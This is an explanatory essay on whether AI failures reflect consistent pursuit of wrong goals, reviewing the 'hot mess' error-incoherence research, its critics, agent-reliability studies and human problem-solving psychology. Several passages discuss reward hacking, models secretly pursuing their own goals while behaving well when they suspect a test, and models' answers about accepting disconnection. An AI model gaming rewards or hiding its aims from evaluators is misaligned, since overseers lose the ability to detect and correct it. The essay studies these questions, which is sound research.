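An employee who inflates sales figures to earn a bonus will probably do it again next quarter, while a careless one will make a different mistake each time. Similarly, if a language model were optimising for a wrong goal, its failures should be similar each time it repeats a task. Reward hacking is an example. If the failures look random, the model is probably not pursuing any single goal reliably.

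### The hot mess survey

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. People who warn about a superintelligence paving the Earth with paperclip factories assume that it would consistently pursue one goal. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals on Earth, yet Sohl-Dickstein describes them as a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour.

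To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four listed 60 entities, which were machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked the entities by intelligence and six by coherence. One person did two of these jobs. The instructions described coherence partly as how well an entity's behaviour can be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

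The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and suggested that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because we understand less of what they do. In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated the theory in terms of bias and variance, which researchers can measure without asking for opinions.

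### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made that measurement, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how far the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

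error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. We can write A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. We then measure error as the squared distance from A, which is 2 for any wrong answer. If a model always answers B, its bias² is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it answers B, C and D equally often, its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its bias² is then 1 + 3 × ⅑, or 1.33, and the remaining 0.67 of the error is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.33.

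| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| A 70% of the time, otherwise B | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A 70% of the time, otherwise B, C or D | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The two models that are right 70 per cent of the time get similar error-incoherence scores, although one makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong and the other makes different mistakes. A model that pursued a wrong goal on some attempts and behaved well on the rest would resemble the first and score 0.70. Error-incoherence therefore depends more on whether a model fails every time than on whether its failures are alike.

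Hägele and colleagues base their main results on cross-entropy instead of squared distance, but report similar patterns with both.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The experiments, from the summer of 2025, covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixing real software bugs as an agent (SWE-bench), and questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question.

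In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about disconnection, it switched between two answers almost every time, though they chose this example because the answers varied unusually widely.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

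This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer on attempts where its uncertainty is high, and on some questions a long argument may be able to support more answers than a short one. In the nearest thing to a controlled test, the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

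The SWE-bench results are harder to interpret, because the researchers recorded only which tests an agent's code passed. If an agent passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence on that test equals *p*. An agent that passes more often therefore gets a higher incoherence score. An agent that fails the test in 30 different ways counts as perfectly consistent, so a low score doesn't mean that it was pursuing a wrong goal. However, this arithmetic doesn't explain why incoherence increased with length, because agents made more errors on longer tasks, which would lower the score on any single test.

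When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the last model in the table, averaging 16 answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.03 and error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.20. Averaging is less useful for agents, which often can't undo an action and try again.

Model size had mixed effects. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger Llama 3 models weren't less consistent than smaller ones on the hardest MMLU questions. In Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

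### Transformers trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained models whose correct target was known exactly. They wrote a simple optimiser that takes small steps downhill towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The bowl was about 50 times as curved in one direction as in another. They recorded 20,000 descents and trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict each step, written out in digits. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, following its own predictions.

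Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of language models, their remaining failures would look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

In this experiment, however, Hägele and colleagues measured variance across starting points. Repeated descents from the same point would have been identical, because the transformers always picked their most probable token. Suppose the lowest point is at 0 and a transformer always covers 90 per cent of the distance before it stops. From −1 it ends at −0.1, and from 1 it ends at 0.1. The average endpoint is 0, so the bias is 0 and all of the error counts as variance, although the transformer made the same mistake both times. Some of the measured variance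 could come from consistent errors like this.

Small transformers sometimes got stuck partway down. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this kind of bias reflects a lack of ability, not a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the distinction was confusing. It seems important, though, because a transformer that stalls halfway down isn't aiming for the halfway point. If someone moved it closer to the bottom, it presumably wouldn't climb back.

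### Rare systems and trained systems

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent errors. In a dynamical system, the current state determines what happens next, or at least the probability of each outcome. A language model fits this description because the text so far determines the probability of each possible next token. Hägele and colleagues therefore call large language models "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers", and say they must be trained both to act as optimisers and to do what people intend.

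They add that optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as a random point on a square has none of falling exactly on a given line.

A simple system with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, repeatedly replaces a number *x* with *ax* + *b*. If *a* is between −1 and 1, *x* settles at *b* ÷ (1 − *a*). It settles at exactly 3 only if *b* = 3(1 − *a*). The pairs that meet this condition lie on a line in the plane of all possible pairs. A line has zero area, so systems with 3 as their goal have measure zero.

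Training easily finds a system in which *x* settles close to 3. If *a* is 0.5, *x* settles at 2*b*, and we can use (2*b* − 3)² as the loss. Starting from *b* = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves *b* to 1.2, 1.44 and then 1.488, so after three updates *x* settles at 2.976. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss instead of picking systems at random, and a value close to 3 is good enough for most purposes.

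The example also shows that settling *somewhere* isn't rare, because it happens for any *a* between −1 and 1. Only settling at a target chosen in advance has measure zero. Training large networks to be reliable optimisers may well be hard, since they are far more complicated and developers can't write down a loss for pursuing the right goal in every situation. But we can't infer this difficulty from how rare such optimisers are.

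RobertM made a similar objection, quoting Claude Opus 4.5 to argue that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that this was his point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to train into a system. But if acting as an optimiser and having the intended goal are both rare, their rarity can't settle the original question of which one training will produce first.

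Hägele and colleagues also say in their blog post that steady progress towards a goal often requires a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but they don't derive this there. On Flint's definition, an optimiser only has to end up near its target, so it doesn't have to make progress at every step.

Their argument about accumulating errors is more convincing. If each step adds an independent error with a variance of 0.01, the total variance after 100 steps is 1. If the system removes half of its accumulated deviation at every step, the variance never exceeds about 0.013. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that agents from 11 families of frontier models drifted gradually away from the usual successful way of doing a task, rather than through a single early mistake. How far an agent drifts should therefore depend on how often it gets feedback it can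 use to correct itself, such as a failed test.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherence", Hägele and colleagues' original name for their measure. The word suggests muddled aims or reasoning, but the measure only compares separate attempts. A model's answers can be stable across attempts and still contradict one another. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) found that models' estimates for census areas didn't fit their estimates for the smaller areas inside them. When the researchers simulated models whose average answers fitted together exactly and added the real models' random variation, no simulation produced a mismatch as large as the real one. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that the length of seven models' reasoning didn't predict whether the probabilities they gave were consistent with one another.

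RobertM also points out that a tiny error can be highly incoherent. With a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, error-incoherence is above 0.999. RobertM asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal the model pursued would not be consistent across attempts or over time.

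The multiple-choice example suggests that high error-incoherence is compatible with a single wrong goal that the model seldom acts on. If a model answers correctly in 999 attempts out of 1,000 and answers B once, its error-incoherence is 0.999. The score is the same whether such rare mistakes are all B or are spread over B, C and D.

RobertM objects that the paper assumes that models don't secretly plan to pursue their own goals. Sohl-Dickstein answers that secret planning would show up as bias, because the model would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. That would be true when the model acted on its goal, but if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, researchers would measure little error of either kind.

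Hägele and colleagues say that we shouldn't expect AI to act as a coherent optimiser without considerable effort. RobertM replies that AI companies are making that effort by training systems to solve very difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein thinks RobertM is confusing the amount of error with the kind of error, because the companies are trying to reduce errors, not to change the mix of bias and variance. This is a fair defence of the measure, but people who fear relentless optimisers mainly worry about how long a system can keep pursuing a goal, and we can learn little about that from the mix of its remaining errors.

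They also disagree about how model size affects the consistency of errors. RobertM says that in most experiments consistency rose with size or stayed the same. Sohl-Dickstein says it depends on how one weighs the experiments, since larger or more intelligent systems made less consistent errors in two of the three settings. But those two were the survey and the imitation of an optimiser. The results for actual language models were mixed, so RobertM seems closer to the truth.

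One commenter objects that random behaviour is sometimes optimal, as in rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent. The objection doesn't affect the published results, because the tasks tested had fixed right answers, but it limits how far the measure can be extended to tasks such as negotiation.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them said "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name than "incoherence". The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the blog post, which the team had written more hastily than the paper. The post originally described language models as "dynamical systems, not optimizers". The current version adds "natively" and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

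The revised abstract still suggests that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The experiments provide only weak support for this, because most of the tasks, such as multiple-choice chemistry questions, gave models little reason to pursue one. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a badly specified objective, and they worry that bias would come to dominate in tasks that did.

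### Newer models and longer tasks

In repeated runs, 2026 models failed consistently on some tasks and inconsistently on others. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 85 hard tasks that involved repairing or completing scientific software. In 28 per cent of model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Results varied between runs on 33 tasks for Gemini, 29 for Kimi and only 8 for OpenAI's Astra. Astra's overall success rate was 63.1 per cent, so if it attempted every task more than once, at least about three-quarters of its failures were on tasks it never solved.

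Geng and colleagues reviewed failed runs by Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and found that most of the failures came from following different conventions from the reference solution. Those consistent failures therefore aren't evidence of a wrong goal.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes an agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68 per cent of runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. Applying Hägele and colleagues' formula to these successes and failures gives an error-incoherence of at most about 0.23. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, and found a different pattern. Over five runs, the model always passed 15 of 32 scenarios, always failed one and had mixed results on the other 16.

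*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) proposes an explanation that would fit both results. An agent succeeds every time on tasks well within its ability and fails every time on tasks far beyond it, so its results vary most on tasks at the limit of what it can do. If so, the mix of bias and variance in a model's errors on a benchmark depends as much on which tasks the benchmark contains as on the model.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of agents' outcomes separately from their success. An agent with success rate *p* on a task gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Their measure of overall reliability combines this score with others, such as how well agents handle rephrased instructions and predict their own failures. Across 15 models released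 over two years, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy did.

Meanwhile, models can now keep working towards a result through much longer tasks. By the lowest of METR's estimates, which are uncertain, GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50 per cent chance of completing an 11-hour task. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour, it would be about 6 per cent per hour, compared with 50 per cent for a model that has a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task.

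A success rate does not show whether a model's errors are consistent. At a success rate of 50 per cent, error-incoherence would be 0 if the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, and 0.5 if it had an even chance of solving each task. The 2025 models became less consistent as tasks got longer, and newer models may do the same, but only on even longer tasks.

Researchers also learn little about what happens within a single attempt by comparing separate ones. A predictor can write as a different character each time, so it might competently pursue one wrong goal throughout one attempt and a different wrong goal in the next. Its failures would then vary between attempts even though each attempt was goal-directed. To detect this, researchers would have to disturb a single attempt partway through and see whether the predictor returned to the same goal.

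## How people solve problems and choose them

Sohl-Dickstein thinks people are a "hot mess", whereas premise 5 is that they solve problems by understanding them. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how people solve problems, mostly by giving them puzzles and recording what they do and say. In their most influential theory, people search for a way to reach a goal, which is close to what language models do according to premise 2.

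### Searching a problem space

*Human Problem Solving*, by Simon and Newell, summarises the theory in their 1972 book of the same title. They hold that a person facing a problem first forms a representation of it, called a problem space, which contains the problem's possible states and the operators, or moves, that turn one state into another. The person then searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the starting state to the goal.

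One of their puzzles is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to match the other nine letters with the other nine digits. Someone who tested five a minute without a break could need 50 days, yet many people solve the puzzle within ten minutes. They begin with the column they know most about, the right-hand one, where 5 + 5 means that T is 0 and a 1 carries over. Each new digit then narrows down another column. People who solved the puzzle filled in the letters in roughly the same order.

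Simon and Newell conclude that people have to search very selectively because they can hold only a few items in short-term memory and consider about ten states a minute. Chess players follow one line of moves until they can judge the position, then return to the start and try another. A computer can do better by keeping many half-explored lines in memory and switching to whichever looks most promising.

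The best-known method of selecting moves is means-ends analysis, which *Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) describes as a cycle. The solver finds the largest difference between the current state and the goal, then looks for an operator that would reduce it. If something blocks that operator, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal and the cycle starts again. In an example from the 1972 book, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the staff that the car needs one, so the parent looks for a telephone.

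### Three discs on three pegs

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver has to move a stack of discs from peg A to peg C, one at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. With three discs, there are 27 possible arrangements. Means-ends analysis starts with the largest difference between the current arrangement and the goal, which is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. The two smaller discs are in the way, so moving them to peg B becomes a subgoal. The medium disc can't move until the small one does, which adds another subgoal.

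| Move | Reason | Discs on peg C |
|---|---|---|
| Small disc to C | Frees the medium disc | 1 |
| Medium disc to B | Frees the large disc | 1 |
| Small disc to B | Clears peg C | 0 |
| Large disc to C | Removes the largest difference | 1 |
| Small disc to A | Frees the medium disc | 1 |
| Medium disc to C | Removes the next difference | 2 |
| Small disc to C | Completes the stack | 3 |

The third move takes the only disc off the target peg, C, so it looks like a step backwards. Someone who never reduced the number of discs on C could not solve the puzzle. Anderson reports that people are very reluctant to make moves that lead away from the goal. Subgoals give them a reason to make such moves. People take longer over moves that require them to set more subgoals first.

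Someone who solves the puzzle this way considers possible moves and chooses between them using an explicit goal, which fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser rather well. If they had memorised the seven moves, they would be using a learned habit instead. According to Anderson, Newell thought that routine and difficult problems differ mainly in how much search they need, and that people pass smoothly from one to the other. If premise 5 means that people do something other than search, the theory contradicts it.

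The theory has not survived in its original form. As Ohlsson recounts in *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012), Newell and Simon hoped that means-ends analysis would be a universal method, and their program for it, the General Problem Solver, worked on several kinds of task. But people often use other methods. In a puzzle about ferrying hobbits and orcs across a river, they made short runs of forward moves instead of building a stack of subgoals. The program also needed someone to write a new table for every kind of task, listing which operators reduce which differences.

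Ohlsson nevertheless defends the broader idea of search. When a problem is unfamiliar, some of the solver's choices will be wrong, and the solver then has to try something else or give up. Ohlsson concludes that any system that can solve unfamiliar problems must search. If so, we learn little about how people and models differ by finding that either one searches. We would learn more by finding out where their problem spaces come from.

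### Seeing the problem differently

Suppose a tennis club organises a knockout tournament for 109 players and wants to arrange the pairings so that there are as few matches as possible. There are far too many possible draws to search through. But Simon and Newell point out that each match eliminates exactly one player, so every draw has 108 matches and no search is needed.

People who hold premise 5 seem to have this kind of case in mind. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" about how people arrive at a representation. More than 40 years later, Ohlsson still considered the theory seriously incomplete for this reason.

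In Ohlsson's own explanation of insight, people get stuck when their first view of a problem leaves out what they need to solve it, and make progress again once they see it differently. In a well-known experiment, people had to tie together two strings that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach both at once. One solution was to tie a pair of pliers to one string and set it swinging. That solution is hard to find if you think of pliers only as a tool for gripping.

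Experts also represent problems differently from beginners. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. Both made about the same number of groups, but the undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or slopes, while the PhD students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy. An expert would put a problem about a spring with one about a slope if both required conservation of energy.

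Anderson treats this as learning a better way to measure how close one is to the goal. On that view, experts still search, but their understanding makes the search much shorter.

A good representation also leaves things out. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people weigh the benefit of including a detail against the effort of thinking about it:

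value of a representation = value of the plan it leads to − cost of the details it includes

Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, and a plan's value falls by 1 for each step taken and each obstacle considered. Someone who ignores all the obstacles runs into one and needs 16 steps, for a value of −16. Someone who considers only that obstacle needs 10 steps, for a value of −10 − 1 = −11. Considering all seven leads to the same route but lowers the value to −17. Ho and colleagues had people plan routes through mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were generally more aware of the obstacles that this formula implied they should consider.

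These results make it harder to contrast understanding with optimisation, because Ho and colleagues explain people's representations as approximately optimal. They also suggest another reading of the grid-world maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered from GPT-OSS-20B. The maps often missed walls, which Arghal and colleagues took as a sign that the model represented the grid poorly. If the missing walls were mostly irrelevant to the route, the model might have been simplifying as people do.

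Premise 5 is right that understanding a problem matters, but for most problems people also need to search for a solution. Simon and Newell reject the claim that the real problem solving is over once a person has found a good representation. If it were, someone who had solved one chess problem would find the next one trivial, since both use the same board and moves.

### Habit and good-enough answers

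People don't always use the understanding they have. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution was to fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice, since 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. People solved five problems in a row that needed this method.

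They then got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The familiar method still worked (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so did the shorter 23 − 3. On this problem and another like it, about 83 per cent of them used the long method, compared with under 1 per cent of people who hadn't done the five practice problems. A later problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The familiar method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the right answer. About 64 per cent of the practised group failed to solve it, compared with 5 per cent of the others.

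The practised group used a method that took little thought but a lot of pouring. Reusing a method that works is often sensible, because looking for a better one takes effort. It is harder to defend failing to find a single subtraction when the method stops working. GPT-4 made similar mistakes with ciphers, writing a familiar phrase where the code required an unfamiliar one. In some of the experiments, Luchins had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the practice problems, and more than half of them then found the short method.

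People also stop searching before they have found the best option. In the 1950s Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, and each flat is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. If they take the first one that scores at least 70, they will view 3.3 flats on average and get an average score of 85. If they hold out for at least 90, those averages rise to 10 flats and a score of 95.

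If each viewing takes two points off the score, the lower standard is better, with a net score of 78.3 compared with 75 for the higher standard. If each viewing takes off only one point, the higher standard is better, with 85 compared with 81.7. Simon thought that people usually can't do this calculation. They adjust their standards as they go, raising them when good options are easy to find and lowering them when good options are hard to find.

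If an agent hands in its work after a third of its time, when continuing couldn't lower its score, stopping makes sense only if it has some other reason to finish early. Such an agent may look like a satisficer, but people who stop early at least save themselves time and effort. People can also take shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a task, as Wells Fargo employees did.

### Inventing and dropping goals

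In all these experiments, the researcher sets the goal. Outside the laboratory, people often set their own goals, and some of these have little to do with efficiency. Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz (2023) found that four- and five-year-olds took efficient routes when they had to fetch something but went to unnecessary trouble when they were playing, much as a child might make getting to the door harder by hopping.

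Adults are sometimes bad at dropping goals. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) arranged discounts for randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. Both groups had already spent their money, so the price they had paid was no reason to go.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models choose goals. It uses data from an earlier experiment in which 175 people played apprentice alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions, selected ingredients in order, and saw whether the recipe was right. A random guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right for potions that needed two ingredients and a 1 in 24 chance for those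 that needed four.

The game ended with a test on all six recipes. The players didn't know about the test and got no extra reward for learning recipes, so most of their effort to learn was presumably for its own sake. Five models each played a text version 50 times. One, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
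|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recipes in the game | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Correct recipes in the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |
| Rounds with an easier potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Same potion as in the previous round | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Variety of potions (entropy) | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

Entropy measures how evenly a player spread their choices. It is 0 for a player who always chose the same potion, 0.69 for one who split their choices equally between two, and 1.79 for one who used all six equally. People's average entropy corresponds to using about 5.3 potions equally, and GPT-5's average corresponds to using about 1.1.

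GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. In its median run it got every round right, then scored 17 per cent on the test, as would a player who knew one recipe out of six. It brewed about 125 potions on average, while people brewed 58 but learned far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, but usually without finding the recipe.

Claude's choice of potion probably depended less on difficulty than on which potion came first on the list. Its favourite was the first one listed in all 50 runs. The table's average of 62 per cent for easier potions is misleadingly similar to the figure for people, because it combines runs in which Claude nearly always chose an easier potion with runs in which it nearly always chose a harder one. In the median run, it chose an easier potion every time.

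Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much more like people. It chose easier potions and repeated its choices about as often as they did, and it learned nearly all the recipes, so the results don't show that language models in general can't explore. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its test score only from 22 to 32 per cent. Telling models to act like the human participants, or replacing the potions with invented words, also made little difference to most results. When a later model, GPT-5.4, played the human version through a web browser, it tended to repeat the same goals and actions whether or not they worked.

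By one measure, people also searched more methodically than the models. They often tried the first ingredient with the second, then with the third, and so on, in the order shown on the screen. They did this about 13 times on average, while no model averaged more than 4. But a model might search systematically in some other order, and it needs this method less because its earlier attempts are still in its input.

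Molinaro and colleagues see GPT-5's results as a sign of reward hacking, but that depends on the purpose of the task. GPT-5 brewed potions better than people did, so it failed only if the purpose was to learn. They also criticise the models because runs of a single model varied less from one another than people did. This matters to researchers who want to replace a sample of people with a model, which is the practice the study tested. It is weaker evidence about how a model compares with any one person, who might also make similar choices if they could play 50 times without remembering the earlier games.

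### Children who explore

GPT-5 exploited the information it already had, whereas most people kept exploring. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who discusses this tension on the podcast Complexity, has long argued that childhood is a period for exploration. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes an experiment in which Gopnik's team showed four-year-olds on-screen machines that lit up for some combinations of blocks but not others. The children worked out the rules, while the language models of the time had difficulty.

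Those models are long out of date, although Gopnik (2026) maintains in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* that a difference remains. Gopnik's research on people also complicates the comparison. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) used a task in which exploring carried a penalty, but avoiding the penalty led people to the wrong conclusion. Children explored more than adults and understood the task better, even though they too expected exploring to be penalised. Adults who saw the kind of evidence children had gathered learned as well as the children did. A model that stops exploring too early may therefore resemble an adult more than a child.

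### Asking whether a goal is worth pursuing

Asking whether potions are worth making is different from choosing between them, and Mudd's essay is about the first kind of question. As Neely summarises it, when people define intelligence as optimisation, whoever controls the objective decides which goals are worth pursuing, and goals that nobody debates become defaults, such as profit, speed and engagement. According to Downes, Mudd fears that people will get so used to being "predicted, nudged, ranked and served" that they lose confidence in asking which ends deserve their allegiance. Kant, unlike Hume, held that reason can judge which of our ends are rational.

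This complaint seems reasonable as a warning about how people use AI, but it is less convincing as a contrast between people and models. Newell and Simon's theory, the most influential account of human problem solving, also takes the goal as given. And assistants sometimes refuse to pursue a goal that a user gives them.

A follower of Hume could add that we question one end only by appealing to another. The parent in the nursery-school example might decide the child would be better off at home today, but still wants the child to be happy. A follower of Kant would reply that we can also reject an end because it conflicts with our other ends, or because we wouldn't accept other people acting the same way.

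Another reply is that people don't choose where their goals come from. Evolution gave us an appetite for sugar, and parents, schools and advertisers influence much of what we want later. *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) uses the problems of designing AI agents to explain why human minds work as they do, which treats AI agents and human minds as comparable. A model that refuses a harmful request does so because of its training, but people's consciences also have causes.

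Even if this reply is right, people can question their goals. Someone brought up to run the family business can conclude that it isn't worth running and leave. The values behind that decision also came from somewhere, so we can't distinguish people from models just by pointing out that training gave models their goals. We would have to compare what each does after finding a reason to reject a goal.

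A fair comparison would give people and models the same information and the same chance to practise. It would test at least these features of human problem solving:

- changing the representation of a problem after getting stuck
- grouping problems by the principle that solves them
- leaving out details that don't affect the plan
- noticing a shorter method after practising a longer one
- stopping when further effort costs more than it is worth
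- exploring when nobody rewards it
- giving up a goal for a good reason, and then acting accordingly

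## Solving a problem and understanding it

Premise 4 is that taking the shortest path to a stated goal is not understanding the problem. The two are different, since a pupil who copies an answer takes a very short path and understands nothing. But a solver can do both, and sometimes only one who understands the problem can find the shortest path. The organisers at the tennis club with 109 players can count the knockout matches in one step if they see that each match eliminates one player. Otherwise they have to draw up all the rounds. The argument's conclusion follows only if premise 4 means that models solve problems without understanding them. Whether they do depends on what understanding consists of.

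### Four tests of understanding

A solver who understands a method can adapt it to a changed version of the problem, explain why it works, notice when it doesn't apply, and learn it from few examples. These abilities are a more practical test of understanding than the feeling that everything has fallen into place, which is what people often mean by the word. Nobody can check whether a network has that feeling, and people often have it when they are wrong.

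Suppose one solver understands why the club needs 108 matches, while another only fits rules to numbers and has settled on "one fewer than the number of players".

| Test | Question | Solver who understands | Solver who fits rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed version | What if players go out only after a second defeat? | 216 or 217 matches | 108 |
| Explanation | Why does the draw make no difference? | Each match eliminates one player, whoever meets whom | None, or a memorised sentence |
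| Limits of the method | What if everyone plays everyone else once? | Drops the method and gets 5,886 | 108 |
| Few examples | Eight players need 7 matches. How many do 109 need? | 108 | 108 or about 95, since 7 is also seven eighths of 8 |

Once the rule is in place, both solvers are right about every ordinary knockout tournament, so ordinary questions can't tell them apart.

None of these tests requires a human mind. We can count how often a rat, a program or a student keeps using a method that has stopped working. But two of the tests need care with language models. A model may have read the explanation somewhere, so explaining a method is good evidence only if the model can use the explanation, for instance to predict which changes will break the method. It is also unclear how many examples a model has seen, because its pretraining may have included thousands of similar problems. Failing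 one test doesn't rule out understanding altogether; most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they keep their balance.

### Shortcuts that pass the usual tests

Training often produces a model whose decision rule works only under familiar conditions. Robert Geirhos, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues named this problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world situations.

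In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but it failed when the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned where the objects were, not their shapes.

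The loss could not have prevented this, because a rule about position and a rule about shape give the same answers on the training pictures and so have the same loss. Gradient descent tends to settle on whichever rule the network learns more easily. The usual test couldn't detect the shortcut either, because developers commonly test a network on examples from the same source as its training data.

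Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell maze walls apart by colour but were smelling the paint. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell draws a similar warning from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, but failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. He had been reacting to small movements people made as he reached the right number. The investigators discovered this by removing the cue and keeping the sums the same.

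### A model that solves hard boards and fails easy ones

Bhatia's model of the 15 puzzle is an unusually clear example of a shortcut, because we know all of its training data. Bhatia generated a million random boards, had a "teacher" algorithm solve each one, and trained a small model to continue the written solutions. The model made exactly the teacher's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, solved two by a different route, and failed on the other two.

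Memorisation can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards and the training solutions started from about one in ten million of them. So the model had learned something general about sliding tiles into order.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way when the board was already solved and it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent. That left at most 3 per cent for the right token, which means a loss of at least 3.5 nats, compared with 2.83 for a model that had learned nothing.

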